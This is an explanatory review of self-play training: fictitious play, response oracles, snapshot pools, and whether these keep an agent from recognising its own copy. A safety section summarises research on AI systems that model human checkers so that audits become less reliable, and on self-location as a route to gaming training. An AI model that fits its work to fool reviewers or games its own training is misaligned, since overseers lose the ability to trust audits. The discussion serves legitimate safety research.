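# Do opponent pools and league training keep a self-play agent from recognising itself?

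## Self-play, copies, and what it would mean for an agent to recognise itself

Self-play trains a game-playing agent by having it play against copies of itself. The agent begins with random or clumsy moves, plays many games, and shifts its behaviour toward the moves that won. DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

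Many systems also train the agent against other opponents. Their designers reuse earlier versions of the agent or train a league of agents with different roles, as DeepMind did in 2019 for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player. They do this to get stable learning and strong play, but it also raises the question of whether an agent that has trained against varied opponents can still work out when it is facing itself.

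### Rock-paper-scissors against a copy

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next move from what it has observed. In most modern systems it is a neural network, but in rock-paper-scissors it can be just three probabilities, one for each move. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

If a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response to it (the policy that scores highest against it) is to play paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. This gain is the policy's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain against it on average. Exploitability is zero only for a policy that plays each move a third of the time. When both players do that, neither can gain by changing strategy alone,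 so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

If an agent that favours rock trains against its own copy, training pushes it toward paper, because the copy favours rock too. The copy moves to paper with it, so scissors becomes the winning move, and then rock again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that plain self-play works well in transitive games, where beating a player means beating everyone that player beats. In games without such a ranking, it can cycle through the same strategies.

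One remedy is to train against a snapshot, a frozen copy of a policy saved at some point in training. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests what happens when an adversary takes away some of one player's moves, using both learning and frozen opponents. In one setup, a single learning agent plays both sides, and both sides keep adapting. In the other, the experimenters freeze a snapshot before the interference starts, and only the player whose moves are being removed keeps learning.

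Several snapshots together form an opponent pool, the set of policies from which a learner's opponents come. The agent in *SkyNet* (2026), built for the card game Skyjo, plays against its current policy in 70% of self-play games and a random past version in the other 30%. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. They use the newest snapshot as the opponent in 60 to 80% of games, divide the rest evenly among older ones, and add a new snapshot every 2,000 training updates.

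Rho and colleagues also write down what a frozen opponent amounts to from the learner's side. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s while the opponent picks action b with probability π(b | s). The chance of arriving in state s′ is then

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the opponent's actions b

(with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous). The opponent is now part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. In pure self-play, though, π is the learner's own policy, so the environment changes whenever the learner does.

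### Systems that lack models of humans, or of themselves

Some AI safety researchers would like capable systems to be ignorant of certain things. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue for caution about systems that model people's values, approval or thinking. Their main argument is that such models can make audits less reliable. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people check the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. A system with such a model may produce a design that looks good partly because it was fitted to the checkers.

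They also worry about bugs. A sign error does less damage in an objective about solving puzzles than in one about human preferences, and a system that accurately models human psychology is already close to one that manipulates people.

The main objection, which Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves, is that a system without human models may be less useful, because information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences. Even if a system proved theorems superbly while knowing nothing about people, it would still be unclear how to use those theorems to bring about a better future. They add that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. Still, they expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Self-play fits their preference for avoiding human models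 well, since AlphaZero's only human input was the rules of the games and the design of the program.

Steve Byrnes proposed removing a different kind of knowledge. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) describes a system that answers questions using a model of the world in which it has no special status. The system might have learned from news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, and be running on that same machine, without its model connecting the project to itself. Asked how to cure cancer, it would output the most likely scenario in which somebody finds a cure. Byrnes's argument for its safety was that a system must represent itself as something that affects the world in order to manipulate people or try to preserve itself.

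A commenter replied that nobody knows how to build such a system. The commenter added that two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and a brain-like algorithm, could well end up with self-models, because knowing that you affect the world helps you predict it. The objection is strong, and Byrnes largely accepted that the proposal was preliminary. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he called the term "self-awareness" his biggest mistake and instead asked whether any step of a computation happens because of its anticipated effects outside the computation. In his view, none does in a simulated robot trained with today's reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). By that test, an agent that recognises its copy within a simulated game has not yet done anything alarming.

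Self-play is one of the hardest training methods to reconcile with the 2019 test. Byrnes classed ordinary reinforcement learning agents as self-aware because they represent their own actions, and he thought his proposal was incompatible with reinforcement learning. Self-play adds another route to self-awareness. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), he defines an interactive environment as one where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. A self-play opponent's moves come from the learner's current policy, so a learner that models its environment accurately has to model itself, whether or not it represents the opponent as itself.

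*World-models containing self-models* argues that computable agents can learn a model of themselves along with everything else. A commenter there points out that an agent that considers every hypothesis up to l bits long, running each for t steps, needs about 2^l × t steps. No single hypothesis gets enough steps to run the whole agent. Self-play mostly avoids this difficulty, at least for prediction, because the learner only has to forecast its opponent's next move, and it can do that by running its own policy once from the opponent's side.

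### Three abilities that are easy to run together

Opponent identification means an agent works out from play which member of a pool it is facing. Noticing a resemblance means it detects that an opponent behaves as the agent itself would. Self-recognition means it represents that opponent as a copy of itself.

An agent can identify opponents and notice that they resemble it without recognising itself. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might remember the last hundred rounds and keep a table of ten known opponents' habits. It compares its opponent's recent moves with the table and identifies the opponent as row seven. It also compares those moves with its own move probabilities and finds a close match, but it still treats row seven like any other row. If a programmer changes the program's policy, it will keep predicting row seven's old habits until new games correct the table. A program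 that represented row seven as itself would predict the new habits before seeing any moves.

Daniel Kokotajlo draws much the same distinction for language models in *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal* (2022). His hypothetical OracleBot has read a great deal about OracleBot and can predict what tools for inspecting its internals would find. But it lacks what he calls self-location, the knowledge that it is OracleBot. If it learns that OracleBot should do something, it stores the fact but doesn't act on it. Kokotajlo thinks self-location matters for safety because a system needs it to turn facts about itself into plans, including plans for gaming its own training.

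Self-recognition could change how an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners who both deny the crime serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Against an independent opponent, confessing always saves a year. But an exact copy that reasons identically will make the same choice, so the prisoner faces either 2 years for denying or 7 for confessing.

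Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, and can therefore cooperate with its twin where classical game theory prescribes defection. Critics have long objected that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the link between them should not count in the decision, and the dispute is unresolved. Meulemans and colleagues answer that the choices are correlated whether or not one causes the other. The agents need not be exact copies, since agents built from the same base model, or that separately arrived at similar solutions, are correlated too. Most systems that use opponent pools play two-player zero-sum games, where the players gain nothing by cooperating, so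 these systems don't test whether an agent would cooperate with its twin.

Doing well against a copy is poor evidence of recognition. *ToriLLE* (2018), a paper on a learning environment for the fighting game Toribash, reports a self-play agent whose strategy worked only if the opponent performed the same actions, which its copy did. The agent did not need to detect this, because training had fitted its policy to an opponent that always matched it. Adding older versions of the agent and random opponents did not fix the problem.

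### What could give the copy away

A self-identity cue is anything in the learner's input or experience that indicates the opponent is a copy of the learner. At least five things could serve as such a cue.

- An explicit label, such as a player name or an index number in the input. For a language model it can be a sentence in the prompt, which experimenters tried in 2025 and 2026.
- Matching move statistics. The opponent opens, bluffs and blunders at the same rates as the learner.
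- Even results. Equal players in symmetric roles win equally often. When Rho and colleagues played their final policy against its own snapshots, 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs, wins fell and draws rose as the snapshots grew more recent. Boxing was the exception: there the final policy won over 80% of games against every earlier snapshot, and only its current self held it lower. In that game the score alone would separate the copy from the rest of the pool.
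- An opponent that improves in step with the learner. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* (2017) recommends self-play partly because the environment always has the right difficulty. The same steady match is a clue to where the opponent comes from.
- The plain fact that the opponent is always the same policy. A learner that never meets anyone else has no need to infer anything, since training can build the assumption "the other player moves as I do" into the policy and no game will ever contradict it.

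Of these cues, move statistics are available within a game, but only to an agent with enough memory to gather them. Results and rates of improvement emerge over many games, and a policy that starts each game afresh keeps no record of them except for whatever traces training leaves in its weights. Designers can also remove a cue from the agent's input. Rho and colleagues let their agent's limb controller observe only the agent's own body, so it receives no direct information about the opponent. They did this to make the learned skills easy for a human player to operate.

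### The hope that a pool weakens the cues

These cues should weaken if the copy is one opponent among many. The opponent's move statistics would match the agent's own only in some games, results would vary, frozen snapshots would not improve with the learner, and the agent would not always face the same policy.

No author appears to have proposed an opponent pool to keep an agent from recognising itself. Rho and colleagues use one because a copy that changes with every update is a moving target for the learner. *SkyNet* gives collapse and oscillation as the reasons, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions.

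Examples of self-play making an agent worse against other opponents are easy to find. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of language-model agents in team games inside Minecraft, had an agent called TactiCrafter play an identical instance of itself in runs of 20 episodes. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy mattered little, its points difference against built-in opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. Where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, it fell from 3 to −5.2 by the end of the run. Evidence on whether opponent pools keep an agent from recognising itself has to come from studies with other aims.

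A simple calculation suggests that a larger pool delays recognition, but that each added opponent adds less delay than the one before. Suppose the copy plays the earlier policy, which chooses rock half the time, and every other opponent plays the three moves equally. When facing the copy, an observer who knows both patterns gains, on average, about 0.059 per round in the natural logarithm of the odds that the opponent is the copy. Starting from even odds, it takes about 51 rounds to reach odds of twenty to one. If the copy is one of ten equally likely opponents, it takes about 88 rounds, and if it is one of a hundred, about 129.

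How closely the pool's members resemble the learner matters more than how many there are. If they all play the equilibrium mix, and the learner does too, nobody could tell them apart by their play, however many rounds they played. A pool of recent snapshots is closer to that case than a pool of strangers, although the boxing results suggest that even recent snapshots can be easy to distinguish.

Some remaining doubt about whether the opponent is a copy may not change the agent's behaviour either. In the prisoner's dilemma above, let q be the chance that the opponent is an exact copy, and suppose any other opponent chooses independently. Denying the crime adds a year to the agent's sentence against an independent opponent and takes five years off it against the copy, so an agent that reasons as Meulemans and colleagues describe will deny whenever 5q is greater than 1 − q, or q exceeds one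 sixth. With a pool mixed like *SkyNet*'s, which uses the current policy in 70% of self-play games, q would be more than four times that threshold before the first move.

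## 1951 to 2017: training against an average of past play

The idea of training against something other than the opponent's latest behaviour predates self-play with neural networks. In 1951 George W. Brown published fictitious play, a procedure for finding the value of a zero-sum game. Each player counts the other's past moves, assumes a fixed opponent who chooses moves with those frequencies, and plays the best response. Berger (2007), in *Brown’s Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, while almost all later authors have them update simultaneously. The simultaneous version is easier to follow on paper.

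### Eight rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They follow the same rule from the same start, so they make the same move every round, and one table can show the counts for both.

| Round | Both play | Rock count | Paper count | Scissors count | Best response to the counts | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
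| 1 | rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1 | 2 | 0 | paper (tied with scissors) | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1 | 3 | 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 5 | scissors | 1 | 3 | 1 | scissors | 0.40 |
| 6 | scissors | 1 | 3 | 2 | scissors | 0.33 |
| 7 | scissors | 1 | 3 | 3 | scissors | 0.29 |
| 8 | scissors | 1 | 3 | 4 | scissors | 0.25 |

After round 4, for example, scissors would have beaten paper three times and lost to rock once, for a net gain of 2. Paper would have gained only 1, so both players switch to scissors. The last column shows the exploitability of a policy that plays each move as often as it appears in the record so far. It falls from 1 to 0.25 overall, but rises in round 4.

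Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this method works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The value of the game always lies between the best average score the first player could get against the second player's record and the lowest average score to which the second player could hold the first player's record. Robinson showed that both scores approach the value as the rounds go on, whichever order the players update in. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, so the records approach a third of each move. The moves themselves never settle, since each player still plays a single move in each round.

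The theorem doesn't extend to all games. Berger recalls that Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the records never converge.

Fictitious play can also converge slowly. According to Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, the classical proof implies that the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. With ten moves each, halving that bound takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), so that four times as many rounds would halve the error. Wang disproved this with a ten-by-ten game in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that for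 some games the exponent is arbitrarily close to zero. Karlin's rate does hold for other games, including a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

A fictitious player prepares for a fixed mixture of all the opponent's past moves, with every round weighted equally. When both sides start alike, the opponent's record is identical to the player's own. The player is then responding to its own past moves, but not to the move it is about to make, which isn't in the mixture yet.

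The actual opponent, however, made the same move as the player in all eight rounds. A player that noticed this could predict the copy's next move by applying its own rule from the copy's position. Before round 5 it would predict scissors, play rock and win, and it could keep winning as long as the copy kept to the rule. Fictitious play misses this because it keeps only the totals of past moves, not their order.

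That opportunity disappears if the copy really draws its moves at random from the equilibrium mix, and the agent then gains nothing from knowing that its opponent is a copy. In any two-player zero-sum game, exploitability limits how much an agent can gain by recognising its opponent, because recognition can at most help it find the best response. A method that drives exploitability toward zero therefore removes most of the reward for self-recognition, though the cues an agent could use to recognise itself may remain.

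### Averaging whole policies

A complete plan for playing poker covers every situation that might arise, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, so counting how often an opponent has used each one is infeasible. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) showed how to average past policies without listing the plans.

The average has to take account of how likely each past policy was to reach a given situation. Suppose a player has two past policies. The bold one raises on every hand and folds if the opponent raises back, while the cautious one raises on one hand in ten and never folds afterwards. The player picks one of them by coin toss before each hand. If it has raised, the odds are ten to one that it is using the bold policy, so when the opponent raises back it folds about 91% of the time. A naive average of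 the two policies would fold 50% of the time in that spot, which would be wrong. The correct averaged policy chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

λ₁ · x₁(s) · π₁(s, a) + λ₂ · x₂(s) · π₂(s, a)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two policies, π₁ and π₂ give their action probabilities, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that each policy's own choices lead to s.

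If a player remembers everything it has seen and done in the current game, its opponent meets every situation with the same probability whether the player draws a past policy before the hand or plays the single averaged policy throughout. Averaging therefore disguises the player no better than a pool does. Someone who sees the raise can predict a fold with the same 91% confidence either way. In both cases, the inference no longer applies once the hand ends, because the next hand starts with a fresh draw.

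Fictitious self-play alternates between three steps.

1. The agents play a batch of games. Each one stores what happened to it in one memory and its own behaviour in another.
2. From the first memory, each agent learns an approximate best response to the others by reinforcement learning.
3. From the second, it learns a model of its own average behaviour by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to recorded examples.

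In step 1, an agent plays the mixture σ = (1 − η)π + ηβ, where π is its averaged policy, β is its newest best response and η is a mixing parameter. Setting η to 1/k in the k-th iteration gives each best response equal weight, as in fictitious play, so in the fiftieth iteration the newest one accounts for 2% of play.

Heinrich and colleagues compared fictitious self-play with an exact version that visits every state of the game in each iteration, giving both 300 seconds of computing time. The exact version clearly did better in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. In a model of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with about 10 million states, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after the full 300. For that result, an expert had supplied realistic beliefs about the players' cards, so fictitious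 self-play could concentrate its sampling on the likely hands.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each agent two neural networks. One learns a best response by estimating the value of each action, and the other learns the average of the agent's past best responses by imitating them.

At the start of every game the agent picks which network will play, choosing the best-response network with probability η = 0.1 and the average network otherwise. It needs some best-response games because the average network learns only from best-response behaviour, and would get no new data if every agent always played its average. The best-response network's memory holds recent experience and overwrites the oldest entries. The average network's memory keeps a random sample from the agent's entire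 history, so that early best responses remain represented.

In Leduc hold'em, the averaged policies reached an exploitability of 0.06. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the random sample with a window of recent behaviour, learning diverged. Raising η to 0.5 stalled progress. With η = 1, agents always play their newest policy, as in plain self-play. The resulting policy was highly exploitable, and even its average over time did not approach equilibrium. These results are good evidence that the long memory matters for learning, at least in a small poker game.

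They then trained agents for limit Texas hold'em and matched them against the top three programs from the 2014 computer poker competition. The agents lost to all three, by 52.1, 17.4 and 13.6 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand.

The learner's opponent follows a slowly changing average of its past play in 90% of games and its current best response in the other 10%, choosing once per game. Whether the learner ever faces its exact current self depends on whether both seats share the same networks. Heinrich and Silver ran a separate agent in each seat, so the learner faced an opponent trained the same way but with different weights. If one agent controlled both seats, both sides would play the average in 81% of games and the current best response in another 1%. They would then use the same network in 82%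 of games, so averaging over past play doesn't by itself prevent an agent from facing a copy of itself.

### Response oracles

Fictitious self-play blends all past policies into one, with equal weights. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) kept the policies separate and used a solver to set the weights. They called their algorithm policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response. PSRO starts from a list containing one random policy and repeats four steps.

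1. Play the policies on the list against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Give the table to a meta-strategy solver, a routine that returns a probability for each policy on the list.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the list and go back to fill in the missing scores.

Take a list that so far holds "always rock" and "always paper". The payoff table, with scores for the row policy, is small.

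| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 |

Paper scores higher than rock against both opponents, so a solver that computes the Nash equilibrium of this table puts all the probability on paper. The new policy trains against paper in every game and learns to play scissors, for a score of 1. Adding this policy gives a larger table.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
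| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium is now a third of each. No further policy can score above zero against that mixture, and the algorithm stops.

A solver that returns equal weights would have done worse. The best response to half rock and half paper is paper again, as in round 3 of the fictitious play example, so the list would have gained a duplicate. Lanctot and colleagues criticise fictitious play in general for this repetition, since it can shift its weights only by finding the same best responses again. They also warn that responses trained with an equilibrium solver fit one equilibrium and may do badly in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. As a compromise, they set a minimum probability for every policy on the list.

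Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the weights. In the table below, K is the number of finished policies on the list. Double oracle is an earlier algorithm that works with single moves or plans instead of learned policies.

| Method | Weight on finished policies | Weight on the policy still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 on the newest, 0 on the others | 0 |
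| Fictitious play | 1/K on each | 0 |
| Double oracle | the equilibrium of their payoff table | 0 |

The last column comes close to showing whether the learner faces its current self. In a symmetric game with one shared list of policies, a weight above zero in that column means that it does. Lanctot and colleagues gave each seat its own networks, so in their experiments it means that the learner faces the policy currently training in the other seat. Their general description leaves the choice of weights open, but their poker runs included the policies still in training. With a minimum-probability setting of 0.4, one of the values they tried, and 20 policies on the list, each policy would appear in at least 2% of games.

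Where the weight is zero, the learner differs more from its opponents than a learner that plays against its own snapshots does. In the standard algorithm, each new policy starts training from scratch, so the policies on the list were trained separately against different opponents and are not its earlier versions.

The learner can still work out which opponent from the pool it is facing, because the algorithm draws one at the start of each game and keeps it until the end. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) specifies the same procedure for populations that share one network. Early moves therefore help predict later ones, and a policy with memory can use them to score higher. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) gave their networks such a memory. In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability, but response oracles won more from fixed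 opponents. They suggested that the new policies had learned to spot an opponent's weaknesses and adapt during the game, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, drawing opponents from a pool trains the learner to identify them as a side effect.

### How closely agents fit the partner they trained with

In the same 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues measured how well agents that had trained with only one partner played with others. They trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment, and repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired each first player with the second player from every run, including its own, and averaged the two agents' combined reward over 100 games per pairing.

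The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average for partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs. The paper calls the effect joint policy correlation. Pairing across runs is a form of cross-play, which means matching policies that trained separately.

The main test game was laser tag in a small maze, with each agent seeing only part of it. An agent scores a point when it hits the other twice, and the victim reappears elsewhere without losing points. Two agents can therefore both score well if their habits are compatible. In the gathering game the agents collect apples, and in pathfinding each gets a point when both have reached their destinations.

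Lanctot and colleagues compared independent learners with a parallel version of response oracles. The parallel version fixes ten levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. The losses in this table were calculated from the published averages.

| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Oracles: same run | Oracles: different runs | Loss |
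|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, small3 map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1% |

(For the small3 map the paper itself prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its averages.)

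On the small4 map, independent learners lost almost three quarters of their reward when they met a partner who had learned the same game by the same method in a separate run. Training against a mixture cut the loss to 15%. Five levels did about as well as ten, while three left a loss of 25%. But in gathering and pathfinding, where the independent learners had hardly overfitted to their partners, the mixture-trained agents earned less with every kind of partner. In pathfinding, they earned 17% less with partners from their own run.

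Each independent learner had adapted to its partner, as the Toribash agent had to its copy, but these losses don't show that it recognised its partner. The two agents in a run had separate networks, so neither was facing a copy of itself. The experiment does show that training with a mixture of opponents weakens one way a policy can come to depend on a particular partner, because habits that work with only that partner earn less reward.

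### Newer response oracles, and doing without them

Later researchers changed how the weights are chosen and how the list grows. The best-known change is prioritised fictitious self-play, which the AlphaStar league used in 2019. Others tried to reduce the computation. With 20 policies for each of two players, the payoff table has 400 entries, and each entry takes many games to estimate. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that playing these games was the algorithm's main use of computation. They replaced the growing list with a window of limited size and discarded a policy whenever the window was full.

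Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, looked instead at which policy should be added to the pool. The usual solvers use only the scores among policies already in the pool. They proved that for any such solver, there are games in which the algorithm either fails to reach equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy in the game.

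Their alternative, Global PSRO, scores a candidate by the population exploitability of the list with the candidate added. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the listed policies can achieve. For a list of rock and paper it is one third, which a mixture of one part rock to two parts paper achieves. Adding a second copy of paper would leave it unchanged, while adding scissors would reduce it to zero.

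In larger games, the algorithm forms several mixtures of the current list, some of them at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the one that gives the lowest estimate. It also adds the strongest counter-policy it found while making the estimates.

In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046 after 153.6 million steps of play. Standard response oracles with an equilibrium solver reached 0.193, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. After only 38.4 million steps, Global PSRO was at 0.160, below the standard version's final result. The advantage is specific to larger games. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the plain equilibrium solver was competitive and sometimes slightly better.

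The candidates in Global PSRO train against mixtures of finished policies, so their own current version is not among the opponents. One network produces all the candidate responses and receives the mixture's weights as an input. These weights are a kind of explicit label, giving the probability of meeting each opponent, but the network must infer from play which one it is facing.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, another 2026 variant, a language model writes each new best response as a readable program. This would make it easier to check whether a policy looks for copies of itself, because a person can search the program for a test of the opponent's identity, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

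For designers who want only strong equilibrium play, a pool of old policies is now one option among several, and some of the reasons for keeping one may be weakening. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, trained agents by self-play alone for games with continuous actions such as bet sizes. Their method penalises the learner for straying from a reference policy, and from time to time replaces the reference with the current policy. The penalty damps the cycling seen in plain self-play, so the current policy can approach equilibrium without averaging. In sequential games the method outperformed neural fictitious self-play, and matched or beat the final policies of response oracles with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. It also played on a par with Slumbot, a strong poker program, in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.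 Response oracles still came closer to equilibrium in a one-shot game whose solution required mixing more actions than the new method's policies could represent.

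## 2016 to 2019: pools of saved earlier versions

Response oracles train every new policy from scratch, which requires a lot of computation when a game takes weeks to learn. Varied opponents can be had with less computation by training one policy continuously and saving a snapshot of it from time to time. Keeping the snapshots requires little more than disk space, because the learner passes through those versions anyway.

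### Cycling and forgetting

A hypothetical sumo game has three styles of wrestling. A charger runs straight at the opponent. A dodger waits near the edge and steps aside, so that the charger runs out of the ring. A pusher advances slowly and shoves the dodger over the edge, but can't withstand a charge. Each style wins 80% of its bouts against the style it beats, and bouts between two wrestlers of the same style are even.

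A learner that starts as a charger and always trains against its latest version goes through these stages.

| Stage | Latest opponent | Learner becomes | Wins against charger | Wins against dodger | Wins against pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charger | dodger | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | dodger | pusher | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | pusher | charger | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The learner beats its latest opponent 80% of the time at every stage, but its average win rate over the three styles stays at 50%, and after stage 3 it is a charger again.

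If the learner faces snapshots of all three styles equally often, sticking to any one style still wins only half the bouts. But a learner that watches the opponent's first step and then picks the right counter wins 80% of bouts against each style. So a pool of snapshots can also reward the learner for telling its opponents apart.

Two of these styles come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), in which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained two-legged humanoids and four-legged "ants" in simulated contests. In one sumo run, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. In another game, two ants raced toward goals on opposite sides. When each ant trained against the other's most recent version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

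The structure of the game causes cycling. Forgetting happens because a neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training that improves one skill can weaken another that no longer comes up. Snapshots help with both problems because the agent keeps playing against its earlier versions.

Pools of earlier versions don't always stop self-play agents from cycling through strategies. In *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 games of repeated rock-paper-scissors, letting them see the last three rounds. Agents that played only their latest version cycled and forgot what they had learned. Agents with a pool of all their past versions did so less, but they still drifted from one style to the next. For example, after playing rock for a while, an agent moved toward paper as its rock-playing snapshots began to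 appear as opponents. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the games each agent played, which don't measure how much the pools helped.

### How designers choose the opponents

In 2016, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Its move-choosing network first learned to imitate human experts from 30 million positions. It then improved by playing randomly chosen earlier versions of itself from a pool, to which DeepMind added the current weights every 500 training iterations. The learner could therefore play its exact copy only just after a save, and it played older versions in all other games.

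Bansal and colleagues made the age limit adjustable. They draw the opponent uniformly from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the opponent is always the latest version, and with δ = 0 it can be any version in the history. At iteration 4,000, δ = 0.5 allows versions 2,000 to 4,000, so the agent faces an opponent from the last 100 iterations in about 5% of games. With δ = 0, this happens in 2.5% of games.

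Hernandez and colleagues point out that drawing evenly from the whole history gives early versions more games over the course of training, because they have been in the pool for longer. If the pool gains one snapshot per game, then after 500 games the learner has met the tenth snapshot about four times on average and the 250th about 0.7 times. They propose instead weighting each snapshot by the inverse square of its age, which evens out the totals because each snapshot gets most of its games soon after it enters the pool. But this weighting also gives about 61% of games to the newest snapshot, which is nearly identical to the learner.

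OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019. It played 80% of its training games against its latest weights and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

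OpenAI chose among the past versions by giving each one a quality score q. The probability p of drawing a version is proportional to e^q. If the past version wins the game, its score stays the same. If the learner wins, the score falls by

0.01 / (N · p)

where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by p makes up for the fact that a rarely drawn version has few chances to lose. With 100 versions in the pool, a version that always loses drops by one point, on average, over 10,000 games against the pool. A version that loses half its games drops by half a point. If they started level, the tougher one is now about 1.65 times as likely to come up.

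Every 10 iterations, a new snapshot entered the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. This concentrated the draws on recent versions early in training, when the agent was improving quickly. As progress slowed, the draws spread over many more of the older versions.

In *Colosseum RL*, Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues (2019) used the same 80/20 proportions for Tron, a four-player game in which players leave walls behind them and drop out when they crash. Each opponent had an 80% chance of being the latest saved version and a 20% chance of being an older one. With three opponents per game, the learner met at least one older version in about half its games. The latest saved version was also frozen, and they replaced it only after the learner reached a set win rate, so the learner could be well ahead of it.

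### An experiment with the age limit

Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers with four settings of δ and matched them against each other to find out whether old opponents produce stronger agents. They compared agents at the same stage of training, with 800 bouts for each comparison, and averaged the results over 30 points in training after the first 3,000 iterations. The rates in this table are averages over the three other agents. They don't add up to 100% because some bouts were draws.

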